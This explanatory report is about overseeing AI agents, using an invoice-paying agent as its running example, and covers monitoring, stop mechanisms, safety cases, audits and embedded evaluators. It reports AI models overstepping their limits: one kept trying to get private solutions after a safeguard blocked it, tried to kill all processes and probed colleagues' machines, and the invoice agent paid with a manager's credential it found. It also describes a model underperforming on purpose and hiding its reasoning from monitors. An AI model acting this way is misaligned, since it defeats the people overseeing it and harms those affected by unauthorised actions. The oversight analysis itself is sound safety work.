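Each extra screening stage is another chance to dismiss a bad action by mistake. The two checks together miss ten of the 100 bad actions, compared with five for the first check alone. Defence in depth does not have this drawback, because an extra barrier gives the company another chance to stop a bad action.

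More checks also use more computing power. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI estimated that its new security controls, which included more monitoring, would increase the computing power needed for some aspects of training by an average of 20% (Fortune, 2026).

The company also has to find out how many bad actions its check misses, which is hard by sampling. The first check leaves five bad actions among the nearly 990,000 it did not flag. If reviewers picked 1,000 of those at random, they would have a 0.5% chance of finding one. A better method is to plant test cases, like the invented invoices for testing clerks. OpenAI tests its monitors on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, and also audits current internal traffic. Planted cases may be easier to catch than real ones, though, because they cover only the kinds of bad action that someone has thought of.

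Some actions may never reach the check. CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* reports on an outside review published in October 2026 by the AI safety nonprofits METR and Redwood Research. The reviewers found weaknesses that they had not confirmed were fixed. They also estimated that only 75% to 94% of OpenAI's internal agent traffic from its more capable models was eligible for monitoring. If bad actions were spread evenly across that traffic, a check that catches 95% of what it examines would find between 71 and 89 of every 100.

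### The delay before a stop

An alert is useful only if someone can act on it in time. The number of actions an agent takes before it stops is its rate multiplied by the total delay, which includes detecting the problem, deciding what to do and carrying out the stop. At two actions a second, a delay of fifteen minutes means

2 × 15 × 60 = 1,800 actions.

Most of those actions may be harmless, such as opening files. But if one in ten is a wrong change to a supplier's record, the accounts department has 180 records to correct.

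In November 2026, OpenAI announced Control Room, a system for stopping model work across its research infrastructure. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, explains how it works. Each research job receives a unique identifier, and a job involving agents must also have an approved safety case. Whenever a job requests output from a model, the software that runs the model checks with Control Room whether the job may continue. After an order to stop, the software starts denying the job's requests within 35 seconds. The delay exists because the software temporarily stores earlier permissions to cope with the volume of requests. If Control Room fails, the software denies all requests.

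According to CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research*, OpenAI's Control Room can stop a process within 35 seconds, counted from when it receives the order. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* describes a rule introduced in August that gives staff thirty minutes to show that an alert is false, after which the process stops if they have not done so. An agent taking two actions a second would take 3,600 during those thirty minutes and at most another 70 while Control Room stopped it. OpenAI wants to reduce the 35 seconds to zero, but if reviews often take the full half hour, cutting the review limit to twenty minutes would prevent about seventeen times as many actions.

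The company could instead pause an agent as soon as an alert appears and review it afterwards. This is more practical when there are fewer false alarms. If each pause lasts five minutes, the 9,999 false alerts in the earlier example would interrupt agents for a total of 833 hours a day, while 100 false alerts would interrupt them for about eight. OpenAI has not published how many false alerts have led to interventions, according to CIOL, and nobody has published independent results for Control Room.

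A deployer can also cap how many actions an agent may take per minute, which limits what it can do before it is stopped. Neither a cap nor a faster stop is enough when a single action does the damage, as at PocketOS, where even stopping the agent in 35 seconds would have been too late.

At the other extreme, harm can build up so slowly that nobody knows there is anything to stop. Chan and colleagues give the example of an agent that hires staff for a company over the long term. It may screen and interview applicants, choose between them and later assess their performance. Bias in its decisions might become visible only across many hires, or many companies using similar agents. Real-time checks work best for clear violations, so someone has to analyse old logs to find this kind of harm.

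### Rehearsing a stop

Until someone has tried a stop procedure, its expected delay is only a guess. An accounts department might assume it can stop an agent in fifteen minutes, then find in a drill that the only person who can withdraw the agent's access is on a train, or that the clerk can't tell which of four agents made a payment. A realistic drill would start with an unannounced test alert and end with the agent's last action, and the department would time each part.

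It should also check what continues after the stop. Chan and colleagues warn that an agent may have started other agents to help it, and that there are no established methods for detecting this. Even Control Room can leave the underlying research process running, although it can no longer get output from a model. If the invoice agent has scheduled payments for Friday, the bank will still make them even if the department suspends the agent on Wednesday.

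Stopping the agent partway through a task can also cause harm. If the department stops it after it pays a supplier but before it marks the invoice as paid, the agent or a clerk may pay the invoice again. To prevent this, the agent could record each intended payment under a unique reference before sending it, and the payment tool could block a second payment with the same reference. The department could also let the agent finish its current step, unless that step is the reason for stopping it.

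Rollback means returning a system to an earlier state. It works for a file with saved versions, but it can't recall an email. When an agent's actions affect outsiders, repair may have to start with telling them. By late October, OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

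Ordinary work still has to get done while an agent is suspended. IMDA warns that staff may lose the skill to perform critical processes by hand once agents take them over. A department whose staff no longer know how to pay its bills will be reluctant to suspend the agent that pays them, so part of the drill should be a day of doing the work without it.

Restarting agents deserves as much care as stopping them. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused its most capable models in research jobs that could run code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then assessed each job separately and found that some could resume under the new controls while others needed further changes.

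### OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI had also paused the long-running model described earlier, which had posted its benchmark results publicly. OpenAI's July 2026 account attributes part of the problem to safeguards that checked one action at a time, blocking forbidden actions and asking the user to approve sensitive ones. But an agent can work for days, and a series of acceptable steps can lead to a result that nobody would have approved. In one case, the model noticed that other systems had submitted private solutions to a problem it was working on. It tried to obtain them, and kept trying after a safeguard blocked its first attempt.

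OpenAI's existing tests had missed such behaviour. Staff identified it because the company had limited the model's internal use and was monitoring it. After the pause, OpenAI turned the failures into new tests, trained the model further and built a monitor that examines the whole sequence of actions. If the sequence seems likely to cross a safety boundary or break a user's restriction, the monitor can pause the session and alert the user. The user can inspect the work and let it continue if the alert was false. This keeps the delay short, but it leaves the decision to the person who is waiting for the result.

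Before restoring access, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be low-severity. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because OpenAI did not publish the number of cases or the share caught, and the model did not necessarily repeat its earlier behaviour in the replays. The test also used only known failures, so it gives little idea of how well the monitor would handle new ones.

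The missed cases may have been rated "low severity" partly because of luck, since two of them could have been serious if the model's actions had succeeded. In one, the model issued a command that would have ended every process it had permission to end on the machine, but the command timed out. In the other, it explored other machines without a good reason and tried unsuccessfully to get into some that belonged to other employees.

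OpenAI then restored limited internal access under continued monitoring. Several weeks later, it reported no serious circumvention of the safeguards. OpenAI designed the first version of the monitor to interrupt work often and has since tuned it to interrupt less. That saves time, but staff would need to repeat the replays after each change to know whether the monitor still catches as much.

### Reading a model's reasoning

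Actions alone can be ambiguous. If the invoice agent opens the shared folder, it may be looking for an invoice or for a credential. Many current models write out their reasoning in a chain of thought before they act. A monitor that reads this text may detect the purpose of an action before it happens. OpenAI's long-running model described in its reasoning how it was getting round a safeguard.

OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reported that a language model could effectively flag another model's misbehaviour by reading its written reasoning, because models often stated their intentions clearly there. But when the researchers penalised models for expressing bad intentions, most of the misbehaviour continued and the models hid their intent. OpenAI therefore advised developers against training the written reasoning directly. This complicates IMDA's advice to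 feed monitoring findings back into training. A developer can probably follow both by correcting the model's actions without directly training its reasoning.

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning was a less dependable guide to misbehaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol's. It was measuring monitorability, which the company's system card, quoted in *Astra Is Hard to Monitor*, defines as how far the reasoning contains incriminating information about a model's misbehaviour. Some tests encouraged the model to evade the monitor, and others did not. GPT-6 Astra was better at controlling what it wrote. When told to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly in tests without being detected, and it sometimes carried out sabotage tasks that the monitors missed. Gizmodo reports that in one evaluation, the model shortened its reasoning disproportionately when merely told that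 a monitor was present.

OpenAI noted that most of the worrying results came from tests in which it had told the model to avoid detection. It found no sign of hidden messages inside ordinary-looking text, which suggests that the model could evade monitoring mainly on tasks that need little reasoning. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor. That result is hard to interpret because a model whose reasoning contains less incriminating information could receive fewer flags even if it behaved no better.

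Tomek Korbak, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, wrote that monitoring of written reasoning "has no good substitute now", according to The Stack. Outside experts were also concerned about the design of GPT-6 Astra. It is a looped transformer, which reuses the same layers of calculation several times and so can do more of its reasoning without writing it down. In a September article in Fortune (2026), several of them worried less about the model itself than that other companies might take the technique further, until nobody could follow their models' reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the forecasting organisation AI Futures Project, urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry standard.

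Deployers can rely less on an agent's written reasoning by monitoring its actions. A bank's records will show a payment to the wrong account whatever the agent wrote beforehand. But they show it only once the agent has made or attempted the payment, so without the reasoning, deployers lose some of the earliest warnings. Probes of a model's internal calculations might replace some of those warnings. OpenAI has added such probes to its monitoring, but it still wants to develop better ways to audit models without relying on their written reasoning.

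### The privacy cost of logs

A detailed log of an agent's work also contains a lot of information about people. The invoice agent's log might include suppliers' bank details, an employee's claim for medical expenses and how quickly each clerk approves payments. Chan and colleagues warn that as agents take over more of what people do, records about agents may become equivalent to records about their users. Governments or deployers could use these records for surveillance. Many business customers also worry about exposing confidential material, and some cloud companies have responded by offering language models without logging.

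A company can monitor an agent without storing everything it does. Chan and colleagues compare this to a messaging service that filters out harmful messages immediately but keeps no chat history. If an automated check examines each payment and keeps a record only when it finds a problem, the company learns about clear violations and collects far less personal data. But it can't search earlier payments when it discovers a new kind of misuse. It would also struggle to find the slow bias in the hiring example, because that may require logs kept after the agent is no longer in use.

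Chan and colleagues recommend collecting more detail where the risk is higher, and giving people who read the logs only the access they need. For example, an auditor might see only monthly totals, while a researcher gets records without names. An investigator who needs to identify someone would have to give a compelling reason, possibly to an independent third party.

The manufacturer could apply this by keeping a full record of every payment and change of permissions, but only brief summaries of the agent's searches. After a few weeks, it could delete most of the text the agent has read, unless the law requires it to keep the text longer. Deletion conflicts with IMDA's advice on permanent records of failures, but the two are easier to reconcile if the permanent log uses reference codes and the names are in a separate file. When the manufacturer no longer needs to know who was involved, it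 can delete the names and keep the record of what the agent did.

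## Organisational structure: who decides, checks and stops

A log of an agent's payments is useful only if somebody has time to read it, understands it and has the authority to stop the agent. In *Responsible AI is a Management Problem, Not a Purchase*, published in The Regulatory Review, Joshua Kroll of the US Naval Postgraduate School argues that assurance comes from the whole programme of staffing, training, maintenance and oversight around a device. His examples are smoke detectors, which protect people only if the building also has an evacuation plan and someone to fight the fire, and aircraft engine sensors, which help only if mechanics read them and make repairs. An organisation has to build such a programme itself because it cannot buy one from a vendor.

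Kroll also explains why a list of requirements isn't enough. A buyer can require software to record every payment, then test whether it does. Safety can't be tested this way, because a tester can prove that a program has a security flaw by exploiting it but can't prove that it has none. Organisations that answer each problem with another requirement end up with many separate controls, and may never ask whether a different way of working would avoid the problem. After the invoice agent used the finance manager's credential, for example, the manufacturer could add an alert for that credential, but it might do better to find out why she left it in a shared folder. Perhaps large payments stalled whenever she travelled, and the clerks needed a way to make them.

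Some safeguards, such as a payment tool that blocks any payment above 10,000 euros, work without anyone watching, whereas someone has to read a monitor's output every day. But people can still raise the payment limit, so the organisation has to decide who is allowed to do so.

### Three lines of defence

Many companies assign such decisions under the three lines of defence, a scheme that regulators began to recommend to banks after the 2007–2008 financial crisis. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Jonas Schuett, 2022) works out how AI companies could use it. The last column applies the scheme to the manufacturer.

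| Line | In an AI company | For the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Operating teams | Research leads and product managers, up to the executive in charge of research or products | The accounts department, which runs the agent |
| Risk and compliance staff | Risk managers and lawyers | A risk officer, who drafts the payment rules and questions exceptions |
| Internal audit | A team that reports to the board of directors | An auditor, who tests whether the alerts work and whether anyone follows them up |

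The operating teams are responsible for managing the risk because they are closest to it. Risk and compliance staff supply expertise that those teams lack and challenge their decisions. Internal auditors check the work of both groups.

The auditors report directly to the board because most outside directors work part-time and depend on what the executives tell them. According to Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, a board should receive one report from the chief risk officer on how large the risks are, and another from the head of internal audit on how far it can trust that assessment. At an AI developer, auditors could examine which tests the company chose not to run. They could also sit in on meetings where staff interpret test results, and interview staff to find out whether they follow the intent of the company's safety policy or only meet its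 formal requirements.

The scheme is popular, but Schuett found no good study of whether it reduces risk. In a 2015 survey of 14,518 internal auditors, 75% of those who had heard of it said their organisation used it. The closest evidence on its effects comes from a survey of 37 heads of audit at multinational companies in Germany, which covered internal audit alone. Managers of audited units perceived a greater fall in risk than managers of other units, but this does not show that accidents fell.

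Critics also warn that when several groups share responsibility for a risk, each may assume another is handling it. Schuett therefore advises companies against splitting ultimate responsibility for AI risk between executives. He considers the scheme most useful for finding practices that look good on paper but fail in use. He expects its success to depend mainly on how a company sets it up.

### Who approves and who stops

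Operating teams have often had more reason to increase profits than to reduce risks. Suppose the software house that sells the invoice agent could earn an extra 50,000 euros by releasing a new version a month early, but with a 2% chance of errors that would cost its customers 5 million. The expected loss of 100,000 euros is greater than the extra revenue, so the release should wait. But the sales manager would earn a 1% commission on that revenue, or 500 euros. If the errors occurred, she would lose a bonus of 10,000 euros, an expected loss of only 200 euros. If she also approves releases, she would gain 300 euros on average by approving this one.

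Giving the release decision to someone who earns no commission removes the incentive to approve too readily. But an approver who is blamed for every accident and gets no credit for a good release will probably refuse too often. The company therefore needs someone senior to settle disagreements, and the board should be able to read the reasons for the decisions.

Stopping an agent should require less authority than releasing it. Suppose stopping the agent on a false alert wastes 200 euros of staff time, while waiting half an hour for the manager's permission on a real one costs another 20,000 euros in wrong payments. The clerk on duty should then stop the agent immediately if the chance that the alert is real exceeds about 1%. In the earlier example of a million actions a day, 49% of the better check's alerts were real, so the clerk should act on them at once. Only 0.9% of the other check's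 alerts were real, so the decision would be close.

Unlike stopping, restarting can wait for a second person's approval, because the only harm while the agent is off is the delay. Saltzer and Schroeder's two-key rule suits this decision. The clerk could propose a restart, and the risk officer could confirm that someone has fixed the cause. The clerk also needs written authority to stop the agent and an assurance that nobody will punish her for an honest false alarm, or she will probably ask permission before stopping it.

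Organisations can easily divide up the work on an AI system without giving anyone the authority to stop it. IMDA describes how PwC Singapore assigned responsibility for a system of agents that drafts reports. The owner of the use case is accountable for its responsible use, a technology risk team advises on controls, a development team builds and monitors the system, and subject specialists approve the drafts. IMDA mentions nobody with specific authority to stop the system. That may matter little when a specialist reads each draft before it is used, but it would matter if the agents made payments.

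### Looking for hazards with STPA

Engineers in aviation, rail and defence use Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to find gaps of this kind. STPA treats safety as a matter of control, meaning the orders that people, teams and programs give and the feedback they receive. In this view, harm can arise even when every component works as intended. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) sets out the method's four steps, which also work for the invoice agent.

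**Losses and hazards.** A loss is an outcome that the people involved consider unacceptable. The manufacturer's losses include paying money to the wrong party and having a key supplier stop deliveries because its bills are overdue. A hazard is a state of the system that leads to a loss if conditions are bad enough, such as "the agent can pay more than its limit" or "valid bills remain unpaid". Negating a hazard gives a constraint, such as "the agent must not be able to pay more than its limit".

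**Control structure.** The analyst then maps who controls what.

| Controller | Orders | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Finance manager | Sets the agent's payment limit | Monthly totals |
| Clerk | Approves payments, suspends the agent | Approval requests and alerts |
| Agent | Submits payments to the payment tool | Acceptance or refusal |
| Payment tool | Instructs the bank | The bank's records |

The map shows that the finance manager sets the limit but sees only monthly totals, so she could take weeks to learn that the agent has exceeded it.

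To identify **unsafe control actions**, the analyst considers four ways each order could lead to a hazard: nobody gives it, somebody gives it wrongly, it comes at the wrong time, or it ends too soon or lasts too long.

| Order | Missing | Wrongly given | Mistimed | Wrong duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk approves a payment | A valid bill stays unpaid | The clerk approves a duplicate | The clerk approves before the goods arrive | The approval stays valid after the supplier's bank details change |
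| Clerk suspends the agent | The agent keeps using the manager's credential | A false alert stops payments on the day bills fall due | The agent has paid a bill but not yet recorded it, so someone pays it again | The agent resumes before anyone has cancelled the credential |
| Manager raises the limit | Staff share her credential to pay large bills | She raises it for every supplier when only one needs it | She raises it before the risk officer has reviewed the change | She raises it for one large bill and never lowers it |

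Finally, the analyst identifies **loss scenarios**, which explain why each unsafe action might happen. The clerk might suspend the agent too late because the alert doesn't identify which agent made the payment. She might believe that she needs the manager's permission, or she might have stopped opening alerts after dozens of false ones. Each cause needs a different remedy: separate identities for agents, written authority for the clerk, and a more accurate check.

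Mylius applied STPA to a set-up from an earlier paper, in which an AI company uses an agent for research involving secret code. He listed six losses, including stolen intellectual property and lost productivity, and drew on a list of 18 hazards. To demonstrate the method, he followed one loss and one hazard through the analysis. For example, the safety team's order to shut down the agent could go wrong in all four ways: the team might not give it when code leaks, might give it when nothing has leaked, might give it too late, or might keep the agent off long after solving the problem.

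He concluded that STPA can identify causes that less structured methods may miss, and recommended using it alongside existing tests and emergency procedures. AI companies' safety frameworks mentioned workshops and expert forecasts but described no systematic way of finding hazards. He also expected that language models could do more of the analysis if it followed a fixed method.

The study demonstrates STPA on a hypothetical company, so it doesn't show how much the method would add at a real one. A stronger test would be to give the same system to a second team that works by discussion alone, then compare the two lists. Mylius cites some evidence from a Google pilot study, in which only two engineers worked part-time for five months on the reliability of a service. They found defects and estimated that an earlier analysis would probably have prevented at least four major incidents, though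 this is the company's own estimate, made in hindsight.

The number of questions grows quickly, and an organisation with 24 kinds of order has at least 96 to answer. STPA also doesn't estimate how likely each scenario is, so somebody still has to decide which ones to deal with first.

### Safety cases

An organisation can use the results of such an analysis in a safety case. The American office might claim that its agent cannot lose more than $3,500 before a clerk checks the payments. With the tighter limits described earlier, this depends on four smaller claims:

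- The payment tool refuses any payment above $100.
- It allows only five unreviewed payments a day.
- A clerk reviews every payment within seven days.
- The agent has no other way to pay.

The office could test the first two claims in an afternoon and check the third against the clerk's records. The fourth is false if the agent can read a folder containing a manager's credential. The argument would then fail even with perfect evidence for the other three claims, and an office that never thought of the fourth would not look for evidence about it. This is why Mylius considers a systematic search for hazards necessary for a safety case that deserves high confidence.

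OpenAI requires an approved safety case for research jobs that involve agents, and has proposed requiring one before training of the most capable models continues. Under the proposal, training would continue only if someone could argue convincingly that it was safe. The usual approach is to rely on monitoring alone and continue training until someone finds a problem.

*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's description of outside assessments meant to complement these safety cases. Apollo Research is to examine four claims about subversion, in which a model covertly works against its developer's intentions: that training did not encourage it, that demanding tests do not provoke it, that no model has attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. The third claim depends on the fourth, because a record without detected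 attempts would mean much less if a model could hide its reasoning. OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning was less dependable than its predecessor's therefore weakens both parts of such an argument.

Mylius cites the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks AI companies are unlikely to produce high-assurance safety cases because it is difficult to achieve strong security and to rule out scheming. A weaker case could still be useful if the company states plainly what remains uncertain. But the person who decides whether to accept it should not be someone who wants the training run to continue.

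### Several companies behind one agent

The manufacturer controls only part of its invoice agent. IMDA's account of the supply chain includes model developers, platform providers, software providers, tool suppliers, deployers and users. In this example, the manufacturer has also hired a contractor to install the agent.

| Organisation | What it controls | What the contract should settle |
|---|---|---|
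| AI company | The model and its updates | Notice before the model changes |
| Software house | The payment tool and the logs | A separate identity and log for each agent |
| Contractor | Which folders and accounts the agent can reach at installation | Who removes access that the agent doesn't need |
| Manufacturer | The agent's purpose, its limits and the staff who supervise it | Who may stop the agent, and whom the suppliers must call |

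All four contributed to the 14,000-euro payment. The AI company trained a model that used whatever access worked, and the software house built a payment tool that accepted any valid credential. The contractor connected the agent to the shared folder, where the manufacturer's manager had left her credential. Each could reasonably argue that another should have prevented the payment.

IMDA says the organisation that deploys an agent remains accountable for what the agent does. It advises deployers to check that their contracts cover security, performance and data protection, and to reconsider the deployment if there are gaps. If an outside supplier reveals little about how an agent works or where it stores data, the deployer should ask for disclosures, narrowly limited credentials and records of the agent's tool use. If the supplier can't provide them, IMDA suggests finding another product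 or giving the agent less access.

Large companies can negotiate such terms more easily than small ones. A car rental firm that buys booking software has little influence over the AI company whose model helped to write it. When PocketOS lost its data, the rental firms had no direct control over either the coding agent or the cloud provider. A contract can determine who pays after such a loss, but to prevent one, somebody has to examine the whole chain before the agent starts work and again after each change. At PwC Singapore, the development team watches for changes to the underlying models and manages updates through a formal process, so that users don't have to notice them.

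### Outside auditors

Outsiders such as customers and insurers can't easily judge a company's account of its own safeguards. Public disclosure helps only partly, because some details are legitimately confidential and others take an expert to interpret. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose in *Frontier AI Auditing* that independent experts examine confidential evidence and publish their conclusions. These auditors would assess the whole company, including its internal use of models, its information security and how it makes safety decisions. Testing a model alone can mislead if the danger lies in the permissions or procedures around it.

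Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about the properties of a particular system. Level 1 is current best practice, and they recommend it as a baseline for all frontier AI. Level 2, which they recommend as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers, involves more confidential information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader view of its risks. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. At level 4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company.

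Readers of an audit need to know its level, because a level 1 audit can find no problem even when the company has hidden one. Audit results also go out of date, because companies keep changing their models and the software around them. Brundage and colleagues want each conclusion to state the conditions under which it holds and to lapse when those conditions change. If the manufacturer raised its payment limit, for example, an audit based on the old limit would no longer be valid.

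Several contributors work for organisations that do this kind of assessment, including METR and Apollo Research, so they have an interest in expanding it. The proposal would, however, require auditors to disclose financial relationships, observe a waiting period when moving between audit and industry jobs, and answer to a body that could withdraw their accreditation.

### Embedded evaluators since September 2026

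In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. OpenAI's Sam Altman soon made the same promise. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives the main reason for such access. Outsiders had often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Those tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which happened much earlier in development.

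The companies and the evaluators soon disagreed about who would control the reports. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had promised them editorial independence. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that trade secrets would reach their rivals. Anthropic said this account did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval rights over the full text of reports.

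Anthropic's first choice of evaluator was Accenture, a consultancy with which it already ran a joint business group, and it agreed to fund the work directly. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that a group of evaluators had argued against such arrangements in an open letter. They wanted embedded evaluators to have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

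On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR would receive employee-like access. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) describes three tiers of evaluator. Evaluators in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish. The middle tier gets more information and can publish without permission. METR is the only evaluator in the top tier and also has company computers, office space and internal tools.

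OpenAI followed on 16 November by announcing agreements with four organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and that Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well the company's internal tests capture behaviour such as deception. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a pilot planned to last four months. The table compares the terms of Apollo's pilot with those of METR's work at Anthropic.

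| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people |
| Conversations with staff | Staff can share information as they would with a colleague, apart from customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture | Staff need prior approval for substantive conversations, or OpenAI has to be involved |
| Publication | Anthropic has no veto but can require redactions in narrow categories | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
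| Explaining limits | METR can say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified | Apollo Research can explain how redactions and other limits affect its conclusions |

Critics consider OpenAI's terms much narrower than Altman's promise. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees. None can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that evaluators can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of organisations, given that nobody had forced OpenAI to do this, but agreed that the access fell short of Altman's pledge.

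Anthropic's arrangement with METR comes closer to the September promises, but a right to publish is hard to judge until an evaluator has used it to publish something the company dislikes. Under both arrangements, the company still chooses which evaluators to admit.

### Paperwork and hidden evidence

All these structures can turn into paperwork. A clerk can sign a review she hasn't done, a risk officer can approve a safety case because the last one was fine, and an auditor can check only that both documents exist. Schuett expects pressure to treat safeguards as a formality when a safety policy requires a company to pause. A pause would be very expensive, which gives the people involved an incentive to conclude that their safeguards are adequate. Brundage and colleagues list the risk of a "checkbox exercise" among the main challenges for auditing.

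Auditors can reduce this risk by testing what people do instead of reading what they have written. The planted invoices described earlier would show whether a clerk checks payments, and an unannounced drill would show whether she can stop the agent. Such tests take time. Schuett acknowledges that internal audit adds friction and that its value depends on whether the auditors can recognise a bad practice.

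A harder objection is that auditors see only what the company shows them. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic's report on the risks of automated AI research relied substantially on internal tests, monitoring and a staff survey that Anthropic had not published. METR says it had seen some of this evidence through other work with the company, but did not review whether leaving it out of the report was appropriate.

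One reply is to give auditors the right to choose their own evidence. Suppose a company has 1,000 incident records, of which 20 describe serious failures. If the company selects 50 for the auditor, it can leave out all 20. If the auditor selects 50 at random, the chance of finding at least one serious failure is about 65%, or about 88% with 100 records. This works only if the company recorded the failures, so evaluators also want to interview staff and read internal messages. In their October review, METR and Redwood Research had enough access to find that part of OpenAI's internal agent traffic was not eligible for monitoring.

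Another reply is to have auditors report directly to the board, so that executives can't soften the findings. But senior managers can still win internal auditors over, as Schuett warns, and a board may lack the power to act. In 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, and some members reportedly felt he had withheld information from them. He returned, and they had to resign. Schuett cautions that outsiders can't tell whether an internal audit team would have changed this outcome. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) similarly warns that outside evaluators may not achieve much if their findings have little influence on development decisions.

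Staff can also report problems that an auditor would not find alone. Schuett gives the example of an engineer who sees early signs of power-seeking in a model while the research lead wants to release it anyway. The engineer could report this to an internal audit team, because the team does not answer to the research lead. The engineer still needs protection from retaliation, and the rules must make clear what staff may tell outsiders.

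A dispute at OpenAI shows what happens when staff doubt those rules. In autumn 2026, the company dismissed three employees, saying they had violated its policies on sensitive information. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their phones. Outsiders can't settle who is right, but employees who believe Balesni's account will tell evaluators less.

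The terms of Apollo Research's assessment partly address this problem. Apollo Research can publish information from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo Research can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo Research can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Readers would then know that evidence is missing, though they might not know what it was.

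## What other hazardous industries show

Long before anyone deployed an AI agent, operators of nuclear plants and airlines had to limit hazards they could not remove. Reactor fuel keeps producing heat after shutdown, and an airliner can't stop in mid-air while someone investigates a fault. Like deployers of agents, these industries rely on limits, monitoring and divided responsibility. Researchers have argued for forty years about how well these safeguards work.

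### Normal accidents

Early on 28 March 1979, the pumps that fed cooling water to part of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania stopped. The reactor shut itself down, and a relief valve opened to reduce the pressure but then stuck open. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, but the operators took this to mean it was closed. Other instruments suggested that the system held too much water, so they cut back the emergency cooling. About half of the core melted, although little radiation escaped.

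In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that accidents are inevitable in systems that combine interactive complexity with tight coupling. Interactive complexity means that small failures can combine in ways that nobody planned for or can quickly understand. Tight coupling means that each event leads to the next so fast that people have no time to step in. Extra safeguards may not help, because they make the system more complex. At Chernobyl, a test of a new safety system helped cause the meltdown.

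A university is complex but loosely coupled, because a lost form can wait until Monday. An invoice agent whose payments leave the bank immediately is more tightly coupled than one whose payments are held overnight. The nine-second deletion at PocketOS is an extreme case of tight coupling.

### High-reliability organisations

Other researchers thought Perrow was too pessimistic. In 1984 Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, of the University of California, Berkeley, began to study organisations that did dangerous work with few accidents, including air traffic control and aircraft carriers. *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) describes flight operations at sea as the most extreme of the activities they studied. Yet the Navy performed well with a young, inexperienced crew and half the officers leaving each year.

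The researchers credited these organisations' practices of treating small faults as warnings, distrusting simple explanations and letting the people who know most about a problem deal with it. They also credited having several people check the same critical step. On a carrier, at least three people control the setting of the gear that catches a landing aircraft, and even the lowest-ranking sailor can call off a landing.

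Flight Safety Australia's *Safety in mind* reports that the US Navy lost 776 aircraft in 1954 and seven in 2015. These totals aren't adjusted for how many aircraft the Navy had or how often they flew. The Navy also redesigned its carriers, for example by angling the flight deck, so the drop was not due to working habits alone.

Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009), in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, criticised both Perrow's normal accident theory and the high-reliability research. Perrow classed aircraft and nuclear weapons as complex and tightly coupled, yet their accident rates are low, while mining, which scored lower on his scale, has a long history of deaths. He classified whole industries, but coupling depends on how engineers design each system. The high-reliability researchers made a similar mistake with air traffic control, which is safe largely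 because its designers made it loosely coupled. The designers divided the sky into sectors and kept aircraft far enough apart for controllers to correct errors.

That criticism is useful to a deployer, who can choose how tightly to couple an agent to the outside world. Holding the agent's payments overnight or keeping the files it deletes for a week creates the kind of slack that air traffic controllers have.

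Leveson and colleagues also pointed out that the organisations in the Berkeley research had nearly complete technical knowledge, stable technology and few conflicts between safety and their other goals. An aircraft carrier in peacetime can cancel flying in bad weather without giving up much. AI developers have none of these advantages. They can't fully explain how their models work, replace them every few months, and lose customers if they wait.

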